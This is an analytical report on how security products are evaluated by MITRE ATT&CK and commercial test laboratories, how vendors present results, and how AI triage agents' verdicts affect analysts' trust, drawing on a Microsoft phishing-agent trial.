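A separate protection test measures whether the product blocks an attack and how far the attacker gets before being blocked. Since 2024, MITRE has mixed harmless activity into the tests and counted a false positive whenever a product raised an alert about it or blocked it. MITRE also records the total number of alerts.

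MITRE then publishes all the results without scores or rankings. Outsiders can analyse the data themselves, and *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) did so for earlier rounds. Few buyers have the time, so most see only the results a vendor chooses to show.

### Detection and false alarms in 2024

In 2024 MITRE tested 19 vendors against the ransomware groups Cl0p and LockBit and against North Korean malware for Apple computers. The three attacks used at most 61 techniques in total, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). That is less than a tenth of the entries in the ATT&CK catalogue, so even a perfect result covers a small part of what attackers do.

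MITRE had also made detection harder to claim in 2024 by dropping the telemetry category, which had given products some credit for recording an action without raising an alert. By counting telemetry, CrowdStrike and Microsoft could both report 100% in 2023, while Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score on a stricter count, according to Techzine.

Results varied widely among the nine large vendors charted in Palo Alto Networks' *The Essential Guide to the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. Their products identified between 7 and 80 of the 80 substeps at the technique level.

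According to MITRE, William Booth, who managed the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates, and that some detected 100% of the attacks but had a false-positive rate of 90%. The detection test included 20 harmless activities, so a rate of 90% means 18 false alarms. In the earlier example of a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day, 10 of them attacks, a product with those rates would flag all 10 attacks and 891 harmless alerts. Only about 1% of the alerts it flagged would be attacks.

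Some vendors seem to have caused this deliberately. Techzine reports that they set their products to turn all kinds of noise into alerts, which no working SOC could tolerate. It also describes a weakness in MITRE's design, where success at one step could depend on an earlier step, so one missed alert could count as two failures.

Forrester found similar differences in the number of alerts. One vendor's product produced more than a million during the evaluation. The number of alerts that the products rated high or critical ranged from fewer than 10 for some vendors to over 5,000 for one.

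### The first cloud attack in 2025

The 2025 round had 11 participants and simulated attacks by two groups: Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking employees, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. MITRE (2025) described it as the first round with an attack on cloud systems and the first to test whether products notice an attacker's early research on a target.

Sophos' *Game of clones* (2025), a participant's account, describes the Scattered Spider attack in detail. The attack began with an email asking an employee to sign in again. The link led to a fake page that captured the employee's password and session cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. The attacker used these to sign in as the employee, register a device and create an inbox rule to delete warnings. The attacker moved into the company's Amazon cloud account, created a new administrator there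 and copied files to outside storage.

Sophos judged most of this realistic, but noted that the "office" computers ran inside the same Amazon organisation as the cloud systems, which is unusual. Legitimate administrators also ran some of the attacker's commands elsewhere in the test. Products had to tell malicious use from legitimate use by context, such as a login from an outside address by someone who rarely ran those commands.

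Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports how products did in the seven protection tests. One test contained only harmless activity, and products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another, in which the attacker changed the trust settings of a login system, because the attack was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. That left at most five tests in which a product could stop an attack.

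### How a result becomes "100%"

Palo Alto Networks advertised 100% detection in 2024. The figure means its product detected all 80 substeps at the technique level, without delays or configuration changes, which is about as strong as a detection result in these tests can be.

Channel Post MEA's *SentinelOne Again Sets the Standard In MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations* reports that SentinelOne also claimed 100% that year, for detecting 80 of 80. Palo Alto Networks' chart shows only its own product with 80 technique-level detections. If the chart is right, at least one of SentinelOne's 80 detections was less detailed. Both vendors could claim 100% because they counted different things.

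Palo Alto Networks also announced that its product blocked 8 of 9 attack steps, which it called the best rate of any vendor without false positives in that test. That comparison would exclude a vendor that blocked more steps but also stopped something harmless. The test had 10 steps, but MITRE marked one not applicable because the product blocked a suspicious connection from China before MITRE's attack could start. In another step, the product let the attacker encrypt files and then reversed the encryption. MITRE did not count this as a block. Palo Alto Networks replied that both attacks failed and that keeping customers safe is "the only outcome that matters".

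That defence is reasonable, because a customer who gets their files back within seconds has lost little. The product stopped all 10 attacks by this standard and 8 of 9 by MITRE's. Counting the inapplicable step as a miss would make it 8 of 10, or 80%.

The claim of zero false positives is weaker than it sounds because it covers only the protection test, which included 28 harmless substeps. A product that wrongly blocked one harmless action in 20 would still make no mistakes on those 28 about one time in four. The company's charts also leave out about half the field because they compare only the ten vendors with the largest market share, including CrowdStrike, which did not take part. Cynet complained that year about vendors who choose their comparisons this way.

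Trend Micro's *Trend Vision One™ Stacks Up Against Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda* (2025) claims 100% coverage of "all major attack steps", 100% protection "across all evaluated attack opportunities" and 100% coverage of the cloud in the company's 2025 results. All three figures are from "after configuration change", and the announcement doesn't give the results of the first attempt.

The qualifying phrases also limit what the vendors are claiming. A step contains several substeps (five on average in 2024), so a product can detect something in every major step and still miss many of the attacker's actions. The "evaluated" opportunities exclude the test that MITRE dropped. Trend Micro writes that, in the cloud, its product did well on the part of the new application data that it could observe. The company lists the misuse of stolen cookies, which is how the Scattered Spider attack began,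 among the areas where the evaluation showed room for improvement.

Trend Micro also says it produced enough alerts for full visibility "without overwhelming analysts", and fewer than in 2024, but it doesn't give the number. Forrester put Trend Micro among the vendors with hundreds of alerts, while CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET had a handful per scenario. Forrester adds that some of the alerts in the larger counts had low or medium severity and might not appear on an analyst's screen.

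CrowdStrike (2025) claimed 100% detection, 100% protection and zero false positives in the same round. Forrester's account is consistent with the false-positive claim, since CrowdStrike is not among the three vendors whose products blocked harmless activity. The 100% protection figure can cover at most five attack tests.

*The World's Best Cybersecurity Vendors Blocked 31% of Attacks*, VectorCertain's press release for a competing product, uses the same data to argue the opposite, saying that no vendor blocked more than 31%. The two sides may be counting different things. If an attack has ten actions and a product blocks the fourth, the attacker never gets to try the last six. The vendor can report that it stopped the whole attack, while a critic can report that the product blocked one action in ten. VectorCertain also gives every vendor 0% for blocking identity attacks, but no vendor had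 a result because MITRE dropped that test.

Allie Mellen, an analyst at Forrester, advises buyers not to trust any claim of 100%. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) quotes her view that vendors making such claims are probably showing only favorable results, using settings unrealistic for a customer, or treating the test as a competition when they should be learning from it. Her first explanation fits Trend Micro's announcement well but fits Palo Alto Networks' detection result poorly, because Palo Alto Networks reached 80 of 80 without retries.

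Her second explanation is the hardest to rule out. The false-positive test can expose a product that raises alerts about everything, but not one whose settings would slow every computer down, because MITRE doesn't measure the slowdown. Chelmo suggests that MITRE should measure the load on customers' machines and test a copy of the product bought from a reseller. Some vendors deny tuning their products. Field Effect (2026), for instance, says it takes part "without artificial optimization".

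### Why three large vendors left

Participation fell from 30 vendors in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) gives 30 for 2023. Techzine's figure of 29 is more likely, because Palo Alto Networks' guide says that ten fewer vendors took part in 2024 than in 2023.

Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 round in June that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew in September. All three gave similar reasons. Microsoft said it wanted to put its resources into its internal security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) said it would "prioritize our product and engineering resources on customer-focused initiatives". Palo Alto Networks said leaving would let it speed up work on its platform.

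In the same statement, Palo Alto Networks says it had 100% technique-level detection in the past two evaluations, although it says in its own guide that no vendor, itself included, had achieved this before 2024. Within a year, the company had broadened a carefully stated result.

Others gave less flattering explanations. Vishal Santharam, a product manager at ManageEngine, told Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE had begun to record the number of alerts, which vendors find hard to keep down, and that the cloud was new territory. Three months before CrowdStrike was advertising its perfect results, Igal Gofman, a director of engineering there, said the evaluations had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity instead of better security.

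SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had both just reported 100% when they left, so poor performance doesn't explain their departure. Their success may have been a reason to go. A vendor with a perfect result can only repeat it or do worse, and Chelmo writes that a bad result means months of damage control. Preparing still takes as much work, but there is almost nothing left to gain. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the facts better than the idea that these two feared the test would expose weaknesses in their products. Palo Alto Networks also hadn't given up on independent tests, since it later joined PIVOT, a new programme from the British laboratory SE Labs.

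Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, accepted part of the blame. He told Infosecurity Magazine that his team tries to make each test harder than the last and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". He also admitted that a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had lapsed.

Techzine draws nearly the opposite conclusion about difficulty. The average detection score was 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023 but almost 100% in 2025, which Techzine takes as a sign that the test is outdated. The two views are compatible, because a hard test drives away the vendors that do badly on it. Suppose 6 of 19 vendors score 95% and the other 13 score 40%, for an average of 57%. If the 13 leave, the average rises to 95% even though the test hasn't changed. Techzine reports that about two-thirds of the 2024 participants detected less than half of the attack, and that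 the weaker ones had gone by 2025. A buyer therefore can't conclude from the 2025 average that products in general have become nearly perfect.

### Reforms and the 2026 round

In February 2026 MITRE set up an advisory council for ATT&CK. MITRE (2026) lists twelve members, half of whom work for companies that sell security products or services, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike but not SentinelOne or Palo Alto Networks. The others include people from JPMorgan Chase, a hospital company and the US government's cybersecurity agency. The council advises on strategy, methods and quality standards, but it has no authority over the programme.

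A change to the test itself may matter more. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of MITRE, promised in its events programme, *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026), that the 2026 evaluation would have "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". The programme doesn't explain either phrase. A single scoring method would make it harder for two vendors to reach 100% by counting differently. If "no vendor-controlled results" means that vendors can no longer improve a published result by changing their settings, announcements like Trend Micro's will have to use results from the first attempt.

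Field Effect announced in May 2026 that it would take part in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations. MITRE published the 2024 results on 11 December and the 2025 results on 10 December. As of 5 December 2026, it had not published the 2026 results.

### What the tests measure about autonomy

In 2024, MITRE credited a product with a detection of any level only if the product had "autonomously identified" malicious or suspicious events. iTWire quotes a SentinelOne executive saying that the evaluation validated the "autonomous and comprehensive detection" of the company's product, and Trend Micro writes that the 2025 round "demanded autonomous" detections.

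Both are accurate, but they describe detection, which a fixed rule can also do without human help. The claims that matter to a SOC are about triage, and none of MITRE's detection categories covers a decision to close an alert. Trend Micro notes that its "Agentic SIEM", the part of its platform sold as an AI agent, was not used in the 2025 evaluation.

The protection tests come closer to measuring autonomy, because a product that blocks an attack automatically has made a decision and acted on it, and MITRE records whether the action was right. Since 2024 MITRE has also recorded wrongful blocking, but few vendors advertise their number unless it is zero. The results are useful evidence about automatic blocking of the attacks in the test. However, the samples are small, and blocking something in a test network has no real consequences, such as locking a payroll clerk out of their account on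 payday.

No round measures how much human time a product needs. The number of alerts is the nearest substitute. If each alert takes five minutes, as CrowdStrike assumes for its own analysts, 5,000 serious alerts would take 417 hours and 10 would take 50 minutes. But vendors can merge many alerts into one case, which may take far longer than five minutes to read. Forrester notes that MITRE doesn't evaluate how easy a product is to use.

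MITRE also evaluates MDR and other managed services. MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE foundation that ran these evaluations, announced a third round covering response, containment and analysis after an attack. The tests can show whether a service works, but not how much of the work its people did. Field Effect, which sells such a service, cites an average detection time of 11 minutes in its 2024 evaluation, but that figure doesn't indicate how many analysts were involved.

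The test that MITRE dropped may be the most informative result of 2025 for a buyer who wants a product to disable accounts without approval. MITRE had planned the attack and knew which actions were malicious, but it concluded that a product could not fairly be expected to distinguish them from an administrator's normal work.

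## Who pays for other product tests and who controls the results

MITRE charges vendors to enter its test but publishes every participant's results. Commercial laboratories also depend heavily on vendors' money, and some let a vendor keep a bad result private. The results they publish may all be accurate, but they are a selection that vendors can influence when they order a test, configure the product, dispute the findings or decide whether to publish.

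### What a vendor can buy

The British laboratory SE Labs is unusually open about this business. Its *Public and private testing* explains that most of its work is private. A vendor can pay for a standalone test of its own product and decide whether to publish after seeing the result. Vendors in a comparative test must agree to publication before it starts, because only one can come first. SE Labs refuses sponsors for published comparisons and funds them by selling consultancy to vendors. It also attacks products while their developers adjust them, but doesn't publish the results.

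A vendor that can withhold standalone results can mislead buyers even if the laboratory makes no mistakes. Suppose a product blocks 90% of attacks and each test contains 20 attacks. The product has a 12% chance of a perfect score in any one test. A vendor that commissions five such tests, each with different attacks, has a 48% chance of at least one perfect score, and it can publish that result and withhold the others. SE Labs raises the same concern about sponsored comparisons. Yet it suggests that buyers build their own comparisons from its standalone reports, which leave out every product whose vendor chose not to publish.

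The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives has a different mix of income. According to AV-Comparatives' *Funding*, vendors enter its public test series free of charge, and it receives money from the European Union, the regional government of Tyrol and the University of Innsbruck. It also sells vendors consultancy, feedback after tests and licences to use its logos. AV-Comparatives names whoever commissions a test.

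A laboratory that sells logos has a reason to pass products, because a vendor can't buy a logo for a product that fails. If a logo licence cost $20,000, passing 11 products instead of 8 could bring in another $60,000. This incentive is limited, because a logo that every product earned would soon be worthless.

Laboratories also coach vendors for other organisations' tests. AV-Comparatives and SE Labs both offer help preparing for MITRE's evaluations. A laboratory may therefore judge a product it has helped to improve.

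After each test, SE Labs shares detailed data with the vendor and corrects genuine errors. Vendors need a way to challenge mistakes, but they have no reason to report the ones that help them. Suppose a product blocks 80 of 100 attacks, and the laboratory wrongly records four of the blocks as misses and four of the misses as blocks. The errors cancel out, so the score is still 80%. If the vendor disputes only the four errors that hurt it, the score rises to 84%.

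### AV-Comparatives' endpoint test

AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), published in September, reports that 11 of 14 products passed its 2026 endpoint prevention and response test. A machine-written news summary, DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓* (2026), adds that the test contained 50 multi-stage attacks, some built with AI, and that the certified products scored at least 92%. AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) explains the scoring for the previous round, which also had 50 attacks and the same pass mark.

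Each attack in AV-Comparatives' 2025 test had three phases. The attacker got into one computer, spread through the network, and then stole or damaged data. If a product didn't stop the attack in one phase, the attacker went on to the next. AV-Comparatives credited an "active response" when the product stopped and reported the attack without human intervention, and a "passive response" when the product only reported it. To score each type of response, AV-Comparatives calculated the percentage of attacks handled by the end of each phase and averaged the three percentages. CrowdStrike's product stopped 92% of attacks in the first phase and the rest in the second, so its active-response score was (92 + 100 + 100) ÷ 3, or 97.3%.

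All 12 products eventually stopped all 50 attacks, so every vendor could have advertised 100% prevention, including the two whose products failed the test. But Bitdefender's product stopped every attack in the first phase, while the two failing products each let three attacks reach the last phase. Bitdefender (2026) advertises 100% prevention again this year, and a buyer should ask in which phase its product stopped the attacks.

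AV-Comparatives also estimates what each product would cost a hypothetical company with 5,000 computers over five years, adding the list price to the cost of attacks and false alarms. A full breach costs $4.4 million, and an attack that the product stops only in the second phase, with no earlier warning, costs a quarter of that. Wrongly blocking one harmless file or action costs $1.76 million. Elastic's product had one late block and one wrongful block. Per computer, that comes to $167 for the product, $220 for the late block and $352 for the wrongful block. The total of $739 matches the published figure.

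One wrongful block therefore costs more than letting an attacker past the first phase unnoticed. The penalty also rises in steps, so two or three wrongful blocks cost five times as much as one. These sums are not forecasts, because the false-alarm cost is a 2015 estimate adjusted for inflation and few companies face 50 such attacks. But the method stops a vendor from winning by blocking everything, because a product fails if its total cost is too high. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), from another series, is stricter still and allows no false alarms on common business software.

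Vendors chose their own settings in the 2025 endpoint test, and their engineers helped to apply them. CrowdStrike used the maximum settings, "Extra Aggressive", and an automatic workflow to isolate a device when an identity was compromised, even if the severity was low. On a real network, that workflow might cut off an employee's laptop because she signed in on holiday. CrowdStrike's product raised no false alarms, but the harmless activity in the test consisted of opening files, visiting websites and running administrators' tools. AV-Comparatives reasonably argues that vendors' experts often help large companies with configuration. It also published the certified products' settings, so buyers can compare them with their own before expecting the same result.

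The two vendors that failed in 2025 chose to remain anonymous. If the three that failed in 2026 made the same choice, buyers can learn little from a product's absence from the list. In a market of 40 vendors, for example, 29 would be missing from a list of 11, but only 3 of them would have failed, and the other 26 would never have entered.

Vendors can also misdescribe published results. Bitdefender claimed the highest detection rate in the 2025 test, but in AV-Comparatives' table, VIPRE scored 100% for passive response, the test's measure of detection, and Bitdefender scored 99.3%. Bitdefender did have the best active response and the lowest total cost.

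Even the laboratory's own terms can confuse a buyer. In AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), "active response" means an immediate alert. AV-Comparatives (2026) explains in its announcement that products run in that test with blocking switched off. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a high active-response score even though its product stopped nothing in the test.

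### PIVOT

SE Labs launched its PIVOT programme on 15 September 2026. Poireault reported that Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos had joined by then. SE Labs' staff had been attacking the products since July and planned to finish in October. The company expects to publish the results in January 2027.

The testers imitate known groups of attackers and follow each attack from the first intrusion to the theft or destruction of data. This lets them distinguish a product that interrupts an attack before serious harm from one that detects it but lets the attacker gain more privileges. SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* says the test also covers how well defenders can investigate the attack afterwards.

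Several of the rules address weaknesses in MITRE's test. SE Labs doesn't disclose which groups it is imitating until testing ends, and it promises vendors no warning of when attacks will come. According to SE Labs' *Inside the PIVOT Pilot*, vendors in a private pilot couldn't adjust their products beyond the updates that all customers received. The public round is supposed to follow the same method, and SE Labs has promised to publish the results "even if they are uncomfortable for individual vendors".

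Vendors still submit their own configurations. SE Labs encourages them to use settings typical of their customers and forbids artificial ones, but somebody has to judge what is typical. The pilot results remain private, and vendors that did badly in the pilot could stay out of the public round. SE Labs named Cisco and Trend Micro among the pilot's participants, but neither is among the five vendors it has named for the public test. They may still be taking part, because SE Labs describes its lists as partial.

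Vendors see their results before publication, which helps them fix weaknesses and gives them time to prepare publicity. Gartner and Forrester can examine the underlying evidence before publication too, so SE Labs would find it hard to favour a vendor without anyone noticing. Both firms also earn money from vendors, but they have their own reputations to protect. Forrester's *How I Apply Third-Party Lab Results In My Security Operations Research* says the firm checks that the tests it considers are not "pay-to-play" and treat all vendors equally.

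Whether PIVOT passes that check depends on what counts as pay-to-play. SE Labs generally funds its comparative tests by selling consultancy to vendors. PIVOT is a comparative test, so vendors' money very probably pays for it, though no single vendor sponsors the result. The promise to publish every result removes the most serious problem with that arrangement. But SE Labs still depends on vendors as customers and has little reason to design a test that most of them would fail.

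### NSS Labs and the fight over standards

Vendors have also gone to court over tests. NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, tested CrowdStrike's product privately before including it in a public test against CrowdStrike's wishes. In February 2017, CrowdStrike sued NSS in federal court in Delaware. It accused NSS of improperly accessing the product through a reseller and asked the court to block publication of the results. The court refused, and NSS published a poor rating for CrowdStrike at that month's RSA conference. CrowdStrike said the testing was incomplete and that NSS had not turned on the product's prevention features.

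In September 2018, NSS sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body whose members include both vendors and laboratories, in federal court in California. AMTSO's standard requires laboratories to tell vendors about a test in advance and let them comment. NSS alleged that the vendors had conspired to boycott laboratories that didn't follow the standard. It also objected to software licences that banned testing without permission. The defendants denied the conspiracy, and CrowdStrike accused NSS of running a pay-to-play business.

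CrowdStrike and NSS settled in May 2019. NSS withdrew its 2017 assessment of CrowdStrike, saying the results were inaccurate and that it had not configured the product properly. NSS dropped the rest of the antitrust case later that year, and no court decided whether there had been a boycott. It closed in October 2020, citing the pandemic.

A retraction made as part of a settlement is not neutral evidence that the test was bad. But the complaint about configuration was plausible, and a product with its main features switched off can look much worse than it is. So it is sensible to let vendors check their products' settings, as long as they can't stop publication.

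AMTSO's standard doesn't give them that power today. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) records a test of eight products that the laboratory MRG Effitas announced on 20 May 2026 and began six days later. Only two of the vendors, Avast and Avira, chose to be formal participants. AMTSO lists the other six products, from vendors such as Microsoft and ESET, as "included".

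Vendors that leave one test may appear in another. Microsoft and SentinelOne both left MITRE's evaluation in 2025, and AMTSO's *SE Labs Q4 2025 Endpoint Protection* (2025) lists them among the vendors in a test published that December.

AMTSO's certification covers how a laboratory runs its test. SE Labs' *How they sell security (and we buy it)* presents the certification as proof that a tester announced what it would do and then did it. A certified test may still leave out what a buyer most needs to know.

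### Licences that forbid publication

A vendor can prevent publication more cheaply by banning it in the product's licence. Software engineers call such terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose benchmarks in the 1980s embarrassed the database company Oracle. CrowdStrike's ban on publishing performance data is a current example.

These clauses do the most harm when each customer has too little data to judge a product alone. Suppose 200 customers each suffer five real attacks a year. Five attacks are too few to measure a product's recall, but the combined 1,000 would be enough for a good estimate.

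New York's attorney general sued Network Associates, then the maker of McAfee antivirus software, over a clause that barred customers from publishing reviews without the company's consent. In 2003 a state court found the clause deceptive, partly because its wording implied that the ban came from laws or regulations. The ruling therefore didn't outlaw every ban on publishing tests.

Vendors reasonably worry that a customer might publish results from a badly configured product. A better clause would allow publication if the customer disclosed the settings and method, so that the vendor could repeat the test. Amazon Web Services has used similar terms.

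### A test of autonomy

A laboratory could test autonomy by letting products run a SOC alone. It would build a network with ordinary staff activity, attack it, and give each product permission to close alerts, disable accounts and isolate machines. Each vendor could choose its product's settings once, before the test, and the laboratory would publish them. For 30 days, nobody at the laboratory would answer the products' questions or correct their mistakes.

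Keeping the vendor's staff out of the test would be harder, because many of these products run in the vendor's cloud, where employees could review verdicts unseen. The vendor would have to record every human intervention and let the laboratory inspect the records. The laboratory could also run its attacks at random hours. If a product took two minutes to reach a verdict on Tuesday afternoon and 40 minutes on Sunday night, the laboratory should check whether employees were involved in the verdicts.

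The mix of alerts should be realistic, so most must be harmless, but the test also needs enough attacks to measure recall. If a product misses none of n independent attacks, the laboratory can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3 ÷ n. With 60 attacks, the limit is 5%, and with 300 it is 1%. At a base rate of 0.1% and one alert per attack, 60 attacks require 60,000 alerts. At AIDA's 11 cents per alert, that would cost $6,600 per product.

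| What to measure | What the laboratory would record | In the payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful closures | Attack alerts closed, and intrusions with every alert closed | The product closes the alert about the stolen login |
| Harmful actions | Innocent users locked out, machines isolated, and for how long | It disables the account of a clerk who is on holiday |
| Human minutes | Time spent by the customer's and the vendor's staff | An analyst phones the clerk |
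| Missing data | Verdicts on the same events with some logs removed | The product can't see the new inbox rule |

The laboratory should count lost intrusions as well as wrongly closed alerts, because the two counts can differ widely, as they did in the Gemini 4 test. It should also include harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as an administrator changing the trust settings of a login system. A product that refers such a case to a person should get credit for caution, but the person's time should count as human minutes.

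Measuring those minutes requires a second run in which analysts handle the alerts the product escalates. A product that escalates 30 alerts needing 20 minutes each takes ten hours of analysts' time, while one that escalates 100 with enough evidence to settle each in two minutes takes less than three and a half hours. Comparing the two runs would also show how many of the product's mistakes the analysts caught.

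To test how a product handles missing data, the laboratory would switch off one source of logs or make some searches return nothing. A good product would report the gap and escalate the alert. One of the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested instead dismissed nearly every attack alert when all its searches came back empty.

The laboratory should publish these measures separately, because a single score could hide how often a fast product locks out innocent users. Every vendor would pay the same fee in advance and agree to have its name published whatever the result. Insurers or large buyers could also pay, since they would benefit from knowing which products fail.

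No laboratory or standards body appears to have announced a test like this by early December 2026. Some of the parts already exist. AV-Comparatives' detection test separates immediate alerts from data that an analyst must investigate and includes harmless administrative work, and PIVOT has complete attack chains. To test autonomy, either laboratory would have to let the products close alerts and record how much time people spent helping them.

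## How claims and verdicts change the attention people pay

How carefully people check a product's alerts depends partly on what they expect, and can't be measured by counting the minutes they spend on them. An analyst who believes a product is nearly always right will skim its verdicts, and one who believes it is usually wrong may ignore them. Advertising can create such beliefs before the analyst has seen any alerts. Experience should then correct them, but only if the analyst finds out when the product was wrong.

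### How trust forms and what corrects it

Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in aircraft, ships and factories long before AI reached security teams. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of that research, defined trust as the attitude that a machine or person will help someone reach a goal in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities, and distrust falls short of them.

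Trust alone doesn't determine what people do. An analyst who distrusts a product may still follow its verdicts when 200 alerts are waiting. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two harmful behaviours: misuse, which is relying too much on automation, and disuse, which is neglecting automation that would help. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, is a form of misuse.

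People who have never used a product can judge it only by what others tell them. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators read a description of an automatic controller's purpose and trusted it highly from the start. First impressions can also last, because people learn about automation mainly by relying on it. Someone who has slight doubts at first may switch to manual control and never discover that the automation works.

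Experience usually brings expectations closer to reality gradually. Suppose an advertisement leads an analyst to expect 99% recall from a product whose true recall is 80%, and each month of use closes a fifth of the remaining gap. After n months the analyst expects recall of 80 + 19 × 0.8ⁿ per cent, or about 82% after ten months.

This only works if the analyst sees the failures. If the product catches 80 of 100 attacks and the SOC discovers only two of the 20 it misses, the analyst sees 80 successes and two failures. The product's recall then appears to be 98%, and further experience will only strengthen that impression. Lee and See add that people watch highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even while the automation makes mistakes.

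Wrong "malicious" verdicts are soon discovered, so analysts learn from experience how far to trust a product's alarms, but they learn very little about how far to trust its "benign" verdicts.

Written warnings don't solve this. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes a study in which 15 people learned about adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic, and then drove with it ten times over two months. They tended to forget the limitations they had read about but never encountered while driving. People will probably also forget a vendor's warning that its product may miss attacks if they never discover a missed attack.

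Asking people how much they trust a product doesn't reliably show how they will behave when using it either. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) led 42 people to trust a self-driving system either too much or too little, then showed them 30 videos in which its accuracy was 95%, 80% or 70%. The trust that people reported soon followed the system's accuracy, but their behaviour still reflected what the researchers had led them to expect.

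### Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested how an AI agent's verdicts affect security analysts. The agent also closes false phishing reports on its own. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft's employees had reported as suspicious. Experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for the analysts to catch. He reversed the agent's verdict on some emails and attached a plausible explanation. For a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, for instance, he used the explanation the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

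Bono randomly assigned 167 outside analysts to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of them malicious. In every set of 25, the agent's verdict was wrong on one malicious email and one harmless one.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What they saw of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Blind | 59 | Those the agent judged malicious came first | Nothing |
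| Aware | 56 | Those the agent judged malicious came first | Verdicts, explanations and accuracy |

Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct, and these rates were accurate for the emails the group received. Analysts who made an honest effort earned between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy. Correct answers earned four points for malicious emails and one point for benign ones.

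The main result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. Bono calculated this as follows:

attacks found per minute = (share of emails read that are malicious × share of those the analyst recognises) ÷ minutes per email

Bono attributes 83% of the improvement to analysts reading fewer emails and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so an analyst without the agent opens eight or nine for every attack, while an analyst with the agent opens only those it has flagged. The aware analysts actually read all 25 emails, and Bono calculated afterwards what would have happened if the agent had closed the benign ones.

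The 6.5 figure also assumes that the agent is never wrong. In Microsoft's own measurements on large random samples, the agent's precision and recall were both close to 80%. At those rates the gain falls to 5.0 times, or 3.1 times if 20% of the emails are malicious. Even a gain of 3.1 times would be a big help to an understaffed SOC.

But the formula doesn't include the agent's recall. An agent that flags all of 100 attacks gets the same score as one that flags ten and closes the other 90, if neither raises false alarms and analysts handle the flagged emails equally well. A buyer can't tell from "6.5 times as many" how many attacks got through.

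With an agent that flags 80% of attacks and analysts who recognise 88% of those, Bono calculates that the two together catch 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, he puts this loss in recall at four percentage points, which is not statistically significant. But he had asked whether recall would stay within a narrow band of manual work, such as three points either way, and the lack of a significant loss doesn't show that it did. The gain in precision is much clearer, with 88% of malicious verdicts right under these assumptions, compared with 42% in the control group.

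### What the wrong verdicts did

The planted mistakes show how the analysts used the agent's output. The control group judged the same kinds of email without seeing any verdict.

| Email and the agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, rightly labelled malicious | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, rightly labelled benign | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
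| Harmless, wrongly labelled malicious | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly labelled benign | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

A wrong "benign" verdict raised the share of attacks that analysts missed by 29 percentage points, a difference that chance would rarely produce. In a set of 25 emails, correct benign verdicts prevented about four false alarms, while the one wrong verdict added about 0.3 missed attacks. Analysts therefore avoided roughly 14 false alarms for each extra attack they missed.

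Analysts who saw a wrong "malicious" verdict did not do significantly worse than the control group. Bono concludes that they were not rubber-stamping the agent's alarms. The time they spent on each malicious email supports this, averaging 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9 in the control group. (His table labels these times as seconds, but only minutes fit the totals.) But each analyst saw only one email with a wrong "malicious" verdict, and by a rough calculation, the results are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 13 percentage points lower than the control group's to 25 points higher.

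The order of the emails may explain part of the difference on benign verdicts. The aware group always saw the wrongly cleared email after the flagged ones, when they may have been tired or in a hurry, while the control group saw it at a random point. The blind group had the same order as the aware group but no verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report those results for these emails.

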